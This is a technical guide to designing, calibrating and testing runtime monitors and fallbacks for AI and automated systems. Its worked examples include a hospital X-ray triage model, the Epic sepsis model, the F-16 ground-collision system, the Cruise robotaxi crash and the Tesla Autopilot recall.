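Conformal calibration instead uses past dangerous cases to set a threshold that keeps the expected miss rate below a chosen limit, α. For the X-ray monitor, where a higher score means a more suspicious image, the procedure is:

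1. Collect n urgent images that the model wrongly labelled routine and that were not used to build the monitor.
2. Run the monitor on them and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number.
4. Use the kth lowest score as the threshold, and raise an alarm for any new image that scores at least as high. If k is 0, the monitor has to flag every image.

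Suppose the hospital has 59 confirmed misses, about a month's worth, and wants to catch at least 60% of future ones. Then α is 0.4, k is 24 and the threshold is the 24th lowest score. A new miss's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 60 positions around the 59 old scores. It falls below the threshold in 24 of them, so the probability that the monitor fails to flag the miss is at most 24/60, or 40%.

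*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) showed that the method needs only about 1/α dangerous cases to meet a limit of α. A 5% limit takes 19 cases and a 1% limit takes 99. With 59 cases, the hospital could meet a 1% limit only by flagging everything.

#### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of past cases the hospital might have collected. With a particular set of 59 cases, the threshold's true catch rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 72%. Sandireddy mentions a stricter method that meets the limit with high probability for the set actually used, but it needs more data.

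The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms. In Sandireddy's tests, the calibrated thresholds met the limits on misses on average over 200 random splits of the images. With a 5% limit, the detectors raised false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of images without fire or smoke. With a 1% limit, they did so on 6.7% to 21.9%. The false alarm rate rose because the detectors found nothing in some images of small or distant fires, and a threshold that flags those images also flags many harmless ones.

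An overall limit can also hide a high miss rate for one type of case. With the 5% limit, the two detectors caught only 91.8% and 91.4% of images that showed smoke without fire, but they met the limit overall because they caught more of the easier images. Faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. In the hospital, a monitor could meet its overall target while missing most collapsed lungs, so the group should check each serious condition separately. However, a month's misses may include only a few of each condition.

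Calibrating the threshold on correct results limits false alarms instead of misses. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does this for a robot monitor, using only successful runs. The hospital could easily do the same with its 882 correctly labelled routine images a day, but it would have no guarantee about misses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), also about robots, describes a method that tests candidate thresholds against limits on both false alarms and misses. If no threshold passes, the method accepts none, and the deployer learns that the monitor can't be shown to meet the requirement on the available data.

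#### The assumption behind it

Conformal calibration assumes that the past cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can break this assumption, and the hospital would then have to recalibrate. The monitor may also catch fewer future misses than calculated if the 59 misses the hospital collected are the ones that radiologists happened to notice, since those may be easier to spot than the rest.

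Simulation can supply dangerous cases that are too rare or risky to collect. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) used 50 simulated unsafe manoeuvres to calibrate an alert that tells a test pilot to abort a quarter of a second before the aircraft exceeds a limit on sideways acceleration. In tests on 500 more simulated flights, the miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum. Both sets of flights came from the same simulator, so this does not show that the miss rate would stay below that maximum in a real aircraft.

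Even when the assumption holds for each new case, failures can cluster. Luo and colleagues note that clustering matters little to a driver who may never face more than one collision, but matters to a company with a large fleet, which could have several failures at once. They found little clustering in two real driving datasets. A hospital group is more like the fleet owner, since one badly adjusted X-ray machine could cause the monitor to miss several urgent cases on the same day.

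The standard method covers a single new case, so *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) modifies it for a monitor that checks a robot repeatedly throughout a run.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model illustrates these calculations in practice. Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018 to warn staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The same arithmetic applies, with cases of sepsis in place of dangerous errors, although the model assesses patients rather than checking another model for errors.

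*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, and only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, so its practical benefit was smaller than its catch rate suggests.

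The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, so the model could get credit for predicting cases that staff had already noticed.

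Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 still used the first, so the Michigan results remain relevant to many hospitals. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that a later review put the sepsis model's average AUROC at 0.65. It also reports Epic's reply that most of the studies covered its first-generation models.

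*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) is the largest study of the second version, covering 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues chose the threshold score in each system that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy in Massachusetts without showing its scores to staff. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did the same with an untuned copy at three other hospitals in the Boston area, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The table counts each hospital stay once, and its false-alarm rates are calculated from published figures where the studies do not report them.

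| Study and site | Version | Stays with sepsis | Sepsis cases caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues (2021), Michigan | 1 | 6.6% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026), Michigan | 2 | 4.1% | 60% | 17% | 13% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026), Oregon | 2 | 6.4% | 60% | 12% | 26% |
| Wong and colleagues (2026), Emory | 2 | 3.5% | 60% | 6% | 25% |
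| Wong and colleagues (2026), MetroHealth | 2 | 1.8% | 60% | 4% | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Boston area | 2 | 3.3% | 62% | 12% | 14.5% |
| Dutta and colleagues, Massachusetts | 2 | 2.9% | 82% | 19% | 11% |

The second version is better. The 2026 study ran both versions at the same sites and set each to catch 60% of cases. Between 7% and 14% of the first version's alerts were true, compared with 13% to 26% of the second's. Even with the second version, about three-quarters or more of the flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower the catch rate there from 60% to about 42%. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

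The figures per hospital stay also understate the burden on staff, because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes and one patient can set off many alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of alerts were true when they counted each stay once, or about 6 false alerts for each true one. When they judged predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within 8 hours, about 4% were true, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. A buyer should ask what a vendor counts as one alarm.

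Silencing repeated alerts reduces their number but can hide the ones that matter. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that silencing a patient's alerts for 8 hours after each one greatly reduced their number, but the share of true alerts remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts silenced later alerts that would have come closer to the onset of sepsis.

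Hospitals also can't copy a threshold from one another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37, even though both had tuned the model on their own patients. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer false alerts but caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Staff would have had to check past cases against ground truth to know how many they were missing.

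## Deciding what happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if someone or something acts on it. The deployer has to choose that action, called the fallback, in advance and check that it can finish in time to prevent the harm. Each of the five common fallbacks can also cause harm under some conditions.

| Fallback | Time it needs | When it is itself dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the output | Almost none for the software, then as long as staff need to manage without the result | Someone needs the result urgently, or takes its absence to mean that nothing is wrong |
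| Hand over to a person | Time to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act | The person is busy, unprepared or unconscious |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Time to switch, plus the recovery manoeuvre | The machine is already past the point of recovery, or the backup relies on the same faulty sensor |
| Slow or stop | Reaction time plus braking time | The stopping place is dangerous, or the stop leaves a task half finished |
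| Continue with a warning | The person's full response time, while the danger continues | Nobody reads the warning, or the harm comes first |

Even withholding an output, which seems the mildest of these responses, can delay patients, because the software still has to put the case somewhere. If the hospital group's worklist sends unlabelled X-rays to the bottom, removing a doubtful "routine" label makes the patient wait longer. If it sends them to the top, the 45 images that the monitor flags each day at the loose threshold delay the 116 that the model labelled urgent. The best place for flagged images is probably below those labelled urgent and above the rest, because about 16% of the images labelled urgent really are urgent, compared with 2.6% of the flagged images and 0.1% of the rest.

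Stopping suits a warehouse vehicle but not an aircraft in flight or a car on a railway crossing. It can also be wrong for software. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave both the old and new copies unusable.

### A time budget

A time budget adds up the time each step takes between the first sign of danger and a safe state, then compares the total with the time available. For example, the warehouse vehicle whose backup controller can only brake travels at 4 metres per second. Its brakes take half a second to respond, then slow it at 1 metre per second squared. Suppose its sensor first detects an obstacle 16 metres ahead.

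| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the obstacle and confirms it with a second measurement | 0.5 s | 2 m |
| The brakes respond | 0.5 s | 2 m |
| The vehicle slows to a standstill | 4 s | 8 m |
| Total | 5 s | 12 m |

The vehicle stops 4 metres short of the obstacle. At full speed it covers 4 metres in one second, so a person who had to approve the braking would have one second to answer. If the answer took 5 seconds, the vehicle would hit the obstacle first. To allow 5 seconds, the sensor would have to detect obstacles 32 metres ahead, or the vehicle would have to travel at no more than about 2.2 metres per second. Braking first and asking the person afterwards is simpler.

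The X-ray service has more time, so a fast monitor leaves time to contact a second radiologist if the first doesn't respond. The clinicians want a radiologist to open each urgent image within 60 minutes of the exposure, and the model labels the image at minute 5. If the monitor raises its alarm at minute 6, the duty radiologist has until minute 30 to accept the case. After that, the software can pass it to a second radiologist, who may need 30 minutes to open the image. If the monitor took its full 25 minutes, there would be no time for the second radiologist.

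Designers should allow enough time for slow human responses, not just typical ones. If they use the median response time, half of all hand-overs will take longer than planned.

### The collision-avoidance system added to F-16s

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page from the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin. Most fighter aircraft once had only warning systems for this danger. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* points out that these depend on the pilot to act, which an unconscious or disoriented pilot may be unable to do.

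In September 2014, the US Air Force began adding an automatic system to F-16s already in service, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it, describes the system as a software update. It monitors the aircraft's flight path, not an AI model, but engineers face the same choice of fallback. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, explains the sequence:

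1. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls into a climb at five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

In one case Shapiro describes, a student blacked out during a hard turn and his jet dived from above 3 miles to below 4,400 feet. The system recovered the aircraft less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground. Handing control to the pilot would have been useless. The military aviation site Fighter Sweep notes that a fighter can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds, while most blackouts can last far longer.

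The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because fighter pilots often fly low or close to other aircraft on purpose, and a needless climb could then cause an accident. The system therefore acts only at the last moment, by which time a pilot who was able to respond would normally have done so. Pilots can also override it.

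Before the installation began, the test team recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Even if those recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in 560. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since then. Some of those pilots might have recovered unaided, but the student's instructor was sure that the student could not have.

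The Air Force could have had the system much earlier. It worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because of an analysis of past accidents. When Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that analysis in 2003, he found that it left out the hours flown, so it could not give accident rates. After adding the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated.

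Civil aircraft could also use a version of the system. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) propose connecting it to the certified autopilots that small aircraft already carry. They want the two to be functionally independent, and they ask regulators to limit both unsafe and needless actions by the system. Their experimental version caused few needless recoveries, but they flew it for only 61 hours.

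### The Cruise robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco made an injured pedestrian's situation worse by carrying out a fallback. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
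| −2.9 | A human-driven car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, and immediate braking would still avoid her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to its video and sound |
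| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually slows the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). It might have gone on for 100 feet if her body had not caused a wheel to slip.

The pull-over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that, despite the name, the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and lost track of the pedestrian. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a left-side camera throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person. One of Cruise's reports found no hardware or software fault, so this is the kind of accident STPA is meant to find.

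The remote staff connected within about three seconds of the first stop, but the car moved again after only a twentieth of a second. The staff later described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps, so they would probably have kept the car still if it had waited for them. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without their approval. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) likewise concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

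Waiting would have blocked a lane of traffic. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed the car to clear the road quickly because people had criticised the company for stranded robotaxis. He relies on partly redacted reports and advises readers to assume that they present Cruise as favourably as possible. Even so, they show that the fallback made the injuries worse.

The F-16 system also acts without waiting for a person, which is the right choice there because the pilot has seconds left and a needless climb is usually much less dangerous than hitting the ground. The stationary robotaxi had no such deadline. The F-16 system also measures the aircraft's position and the height of the terrain, the facts that make its manoeuvre safe. For a car that has been in a collision, the equivalent fact is where every person is, including anyone underneath it. Koopman says this should be unambiguous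 before the car moves. If it isn't, the car should stay where it is and call for help.

### When the fallback is a person

Most deployers rely on a person at some point, and that person can fail in ways the time budget does not cover. They may favour an automated system's suggestion over their own judgement (automation bias) or respond less to alarms after seeing many false ones (alarm fatigue). They may also do a task worse when they have to take over, because the system usually does it and they no longer practise it (skill loss).

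*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a controlled study, shows how strong automation bias can be. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image carried a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

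| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The study compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions but doesn't compare either with unaided readings, so it does not show how many of these images the radiologists would have misjudged alone. The suggestions in the study were wrong unusually often. If the same percentages held with a system that was right 95% of the time, the inexperienced group would be right about 77% of the time overall and the very experienced group about 80%. Nearly all the harm would fall on the few patients for whom the suggestion was wrong.

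A newer pilot study, published in July 2026 by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham, includes the missing comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results. Ten readers interpreted cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. On cancers the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these cases slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods. *Automation bias in action*, a meeting abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues about what appears to be the same experiment, gives the readers' median experience as 14 years.

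False marks had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, up from 21% when they read alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that readers may dismiss false marks, and they advise vendors to focus on reducing missed cancers. The experiment used only 60 cases. Every reader also worked alone first, so familiarity with the images may explain some of the difference.

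AI can improve radiologists' overall results by helping on the many cases it gets right, even if it misleads them on the few it gets wrong. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 study of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, found that radiologists' average AUROC was higher with AI than without. In the X-ray service, radiologists may still be less careful with urgent images that the monitor misses, because it raised no alarm.

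Automation bias can also weaken the response to a true alarm, because the radiologist sees the model's "routine" label too. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of the urgent cases the model missed, but radiologists recognise only 70% of those as urgent when they open the images. Together they catch 42% of the missed cases, so a deployer that tests the monitor alone will overestimate the protection.

#### Alarm fatigue and loss of skill

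At the loose threshold, nearly all the flagged images that a radiologist opens are correctly labelled. Someone who finds nothing in dozens of images may reasonably expect to find nothing in the next. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology, says that image readers miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer. Anthropic found a similar decline in its trial of people approving a coding agent's commands, where testers blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session. The trial does not separate boredom or tiredness from the effect of many harmless requests, but the deployer has to deal with the decline whatever its cause.

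The X-ray group might notice skill loss only when it has to switch the model off. After two years of relying on the model's labels, staff may be slower at picking urgent cases from a mixed queue, and newer radiologists may never have done it. Neither mammography experiment followed readers long enough to measure skill loss. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna calls for particular care in preparing residents and young radiologists, and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

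### What helps the person respond

The most direct evidence supports independent first readings, in which a radiologist records a finding on a flagged image before seeing the model's label. The Nottingham readers found 71% of the cancers the tool missed when they worked without it, so a first reading should catch some findings that radiologists would otherwise miss. But the study did not test a first reading followed by the AI's opinion, and readers might change a correct answer once they see that opinion. In the X-ray service, first readings would add little work for flagged images because radiologists have to read them anyway.

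Seeded test cases are known cases that the deployer mixes into live work without telling staff which they are. If the group added five archived urgent images a day to the 45 flagged ones, the share of urgent images among those its radiologists read would rise from 2.6% to about 12%. The extra images would take 20 minutes a day to read, at 4 minutes each. The group would also learn how often its radiologists recognise urgent images. After a month they would have read 150 seeded images, and if they had recognised 135 of them, their true recognition rate would probably be between 84% and 94%.

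Seeding is a well-supported way to measure how people respond, since Anthropic's trial used planted commands to show how few its testers blocked. It is less certain that seeding keeps people alert. Wolfe's point about rare disease suggests that it should help, but the mammography studies did not test this. The software must also remove each seeded image before anyone contacts a patient about it.

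Two results together give indirect but good reason to limit how many alarms one person handles in a session. One is the decline in Anthropic's trial. The other is Chen and colleagues' finding that readers took a median of 34 seconds on cases with four or more AI marks, compared with 25 seconds on cases with none. Neither result identifies a safe number. The X-ray group could start with the 20 extra readings a day that its radiologists can manage, divide them between shifts and use the seeded images to check whether performance falls late in a shift.

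Experience and expert judgement support holding drills. Cruise had a written plan for responding to crashes, but its staff did not follow it because they found it "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice. The X-ray group could hold a drill every three months in which the duty manager switches off the labels for an hour and extra radiologists sort the queue by hand. This would give staff practice and show how long the switch takes and whether everyone knows whom to call. A drill on live patients needs the extra radiologists, so the group may prefer to use a copy of the worklist.

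According to RSNA, the society that published his study, Dratsch has suggested other measures, including showing the probability behind each AI output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. These proposals are reasonable, but his experiment did not test them. Displaying a badly calibrated probability could also mislead readers.

### The Tesla Autopilot recall

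Tesla's Autopilot controls the car's speed and steering, but the driver is the fallback and must supervise constantly and take over when necessary. The car monitors whether the driver is paying attention. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024) describes the US road safety regulator's investigation into whether those checks were strong enough.

NHTSA analysed 956 Tesla crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. It set aside 489 because they were unrelated, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the data were insufficient. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Another 145 cars left the road in slippery conditions, and 111 left it after the driver accidentally switched off the steering function. At least 13 of the crashes killed someone. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's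 checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that encouraged drivers to trust it so much.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall covering about 2.03 million cars, although Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reports that it did not agree with the regulator's findings. Owners did not have to visit a garage, because Tesla sent the remedy as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its five parts:

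| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers are unsure which functions are on | An optional setting starts Autopilot with a single pull, and an accidental steering override then turns off speed control as well as steering |
| Drivers use Autopilot off highways | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | More monitoring in the first moments |
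| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns of Autopilot, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, placed higher on the screen in two models |

On 25 April 2024, the regulator closed the first investigation and opened a second to find out whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists crashes after the update and the agency's own early tests among the reasons. The regulator had identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal collisions, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental steering override, so all three of the original crash types were still occurring.

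In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's engineers found no difference in when warnings began between the updated and older software. The update may have improved the warnings in other conditions. The engineers also found that a driver could turn the single-pull setting on or off while driving, and it was off by default in cars already on the road that received the update. Tesla had meanwhile changed the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation. It had also released separate updates to reduce skidding crashes and collisions in turning lanes, and NHTSA asked why these were not part of the recall.

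The twenty crashes show that the remedy did not prevent every crash of these types. They can't show whether it reduced the crash rate, because calculating a rate requires a measure of use. The early F-16 accident analysis was unusable for the same reason. NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. Even that comparison could mislead, because owners who install an update promptly may drive differently from those who do not.

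By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. No closing report for the second investigation has been found, so its current status and the effect of the remedy remain unconfirmed. A deployer that strengthens a monitor by software update can reduce this uncertainty by recording use and near misses before and after the change.

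### Who may override, suspend and restart

ECRI, a US nonprofit that runs a reporting network for problems with medical devices, advises hospitals to decide who holds these powers before they introduce an AI tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a November 2026 talk by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker. He asked, "Who has the authority?" and questioned how much protection a clinician's brief glance at an AI-read X-ray provides. A hospital has to define what the reviewer should check, and it has to audit whether the check works.

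Health Data Management divides the question of authority into three decisions: an immediate override, a suspension across a unit and a return to use. For the X-ray service, the hospital group could assign them as follows:

| Decision | Who makes it | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Override one result | Any radiologist on duty | Own judgement, without asking anyone |
| Suspend the labels | The duty manager, day or night | Written criteria, or a radiologist's report of repeated errors |
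| Restart the labels | The head of radiology and the clinical safety lead together | A known cause, a repair and a successful test on stored images |

One person should be able to suspend the model, but restarting it should require two people, because a needless suspension usually lasts hours while a premature restart can repeat the original harm. The written criteria need to distinguish a failed monitor from a failed model. If only the monitor stops working, the model still moves most of the urgent patients forward, so the duty manager should keep the labels on, warn the radiologists and get the monitor repaired. If the model starts labelling everything routine, the manager should suspend it at once and call in extra readers.

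The people with authority also need the facts. Cruise's remote contractors in Arizona saw and heard the crash within seconds. Its incident team in San Francisco at first rated the event a minor collision, and its crisis team didn't confirm that the car had dragged a pedestrian until more than six hours after the crash. Cruise kept its other robotaxis on the road, and its chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event. California's vehicle regulator suspended the company's permits on 24 October.

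For each of the three decisions, the hospital group should therefore name a deputy and a person who must pass on the information, and log who decided what and when. Those names may later matter for legal blame, so staff need the training and time to follow the protocol. The provider can advise on a restart, but it should not be able to switch the labels back on remotely while the hospital is investigating.

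## Testing the monitor and arguing that it makes the system safer

A deployer should test a new monitor before its alarms change anyone's work, because a bad monitor can fail to protect patients and can also delay them. Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues point out in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* that a monitor is itself software and needs its own tests. They expect it to be easier to test than the model because it gives a single yes-or-no verdict. That is true of the software, but the catch rate is harder to test because the deployer can measure it only on the model's dangerous errors, and the invented hospital group has just two of those a day.

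### From stored cases to full release

Suppose the group wants the monitor to catch more than half of the missed urgent X-rays and to raise no more than about 50 alarms a day. It plans to use the loose threshold, with an expected catch rate of 60% and about 45 alarms a day. It could test the monitor in this order:

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
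| Replay of past cases | Whether the monitor flags misses that radiologists later found | Live data, delays, misses that nobody found | It catches about 60% of misses that played no part in building or tuning it |
| Injected faults | Whether alarms and fallbacks work when something breaks | How often things break | Every fault on the list gets the planned response |
| Shadow mode | Catch rate, false alarms and delays on live images | How staff respond | The group has 95% confidence that the catch rate exceeds 50%, and alarms arrive within 25 minutes of the label |
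| Limited release | Whether radiologists act in time | Rare failures, conditions at other hospitals | Radiologists open flagged images within 60 minutes of the exposure, and images labelled urgent wait no longer than before |
| Full release | Results at every site | Later changes | The monitor stays on while it meets the same limits |

Replay takes few resources, but it is easy to invalidate the test by reusing cases that helped to set the threshold. If the group used 59 misses to calibrate the monitor, it needs to test the monitor on a different set. Stored images may also differ from live ones, for example because a technician has since rotated them or corrected the patient's details.

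In the second stage, engineers deliberately cause faults. They can disconnect the monitor from the network, send it a blank image, or stop its detector while leaving its regular "I am running" signal on. They should also send an alarm to a radiologist who has agreed not to answer, to see whether it then reaches the second radiologist. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest artificially altering inputs and checking that the monitor recognises them as unusual. This fairly tests an out-of-distribution detector, but it doesn't give a catch rate.

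When the model controls a machine, engineers need to test the whole machine, usually in simulation. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann used a flight simulator to test an uncrewed aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. They compared two neural networks that made different errors when tested alone. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily, because the controller that turned their estimates into rudder commands tolerated the errors. Testing only the networks would have given a misleading picture of the danger. He and Schumann also require that switching to a fallback causes no sudden jolt and that the system doesn't switch repeatedly between controllers, which engineers can check only by including the switch in the test.

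The next step is shadow mode, in which the monitor receives live images and the software records its alarms, but the reading order stays the same. The radiologists who supply the ground truth must not see those alarms, because automation bias could affect their answers. Strict shadow running also raises an ethical problem, since in a month the monitor would identify more than 30 urgent patients whom the model had missed, and nobody would be told. The group should have a clinician outside the reading room check the alarms as they arrive and step in for any urgent patient. The catch rate remains valid as long as someone also reads every unflagged image.

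Shadow mode is less informative when the monitor's action would change what happens next. If the monitor would have braked a warehouse vehicle, the rest of the recording only shows what happened without the braking. Engineers can count the alarms and judge whether each was justified, but they need simulation or a closed test track to see what would have happened if the vehicle had braked.

In the limited release, radiologists act on the alarms for the first time. If the group starts with one hospital that takes 200 of the 1,000 daily X-rays, its radiologists would receive about 9 alarms a day. In a month, the model would miss only about 12 urgent cases there, too few to measure the catch rate again, so the group should use this stage to find out whether radiologists respond to the alarms. After that, it can add the other hospitals one at a time, so that an unexpected problem affects only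 one site.

These results apply to a particular version of the model and the monitor, so changing either means repeating some of the tests. This is one reason to prefer models that do not keep learning in service. MAA (2025), a notice from the UK's Military Aviation Authority, recommends that early uses of machine learning in aircraft rely on models that stay fixed and work within a defined operating domain.

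### How many cases a test needs

A monitor that catches 6 of the first 10 misses may have a true catch rate well below 50%. To rule that out with 95% confidence, the group needs roughly

n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

missed cases. Here p is the observed catch rate, d is the gap between it and the minimum, and z is 1.645, the value for a one-sided test. The test is one-sided because the group only needs to know whether the rate is too low. With an observed rate of 60% and a minimum of 50%, n is 2.706 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 65 misses. At 2 misses a day, that takes 33 days of shadow running, with a person reading every one of the 884 routine images each day.

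The 33 days are a minimum. The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives about 80 misses, or 40 days. Even then, if the true catch rate is 60%, about half of such trials will measure a lower rate and fail. For an 80% chance of passing, the group should plan for about 150 misses, or two and a half months. If the monitor catches only 55% in the trial, the group would need about 270 misses to show that the true catch rate exceeds 50%.

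If radiologists read only a random 50 of the routine images each day, they would have less to read, but they would take about 19 months to find 65 misses. The archive is a better source. A year of stored images contains about 730 misses, enough to measure the catch rate to within 4 percentage points, provided that radiologists have read all the images and the model has not changed. Shadow mode is then needed only to check that live images give similar results, which is easier.

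The false-alarm rate takes much less time to measure because the model gives 882 correct routine labels a day. After one week, an observed rate of 5% would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. A vendor's week-long pilot can therefore measure the false-alarm rate reliably but give almost no information about the catch rate.

#### Trials without a failure

Some tests should produce no failures. For example, every alarm should reach a radiologist. If the true chance of losing an alarm is p, the chance of seeing no loss in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, the deployer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

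If the group sends 300 test alarms and all arrive, the loss rate is probably below 1%. If one goes missing, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so the group would need about 470 trials to make the same claim. The rule also applies to the limited release, where even if radiologists open all of a month's 270 alarms in time, the true share opened late could still be as high as 1.1%.

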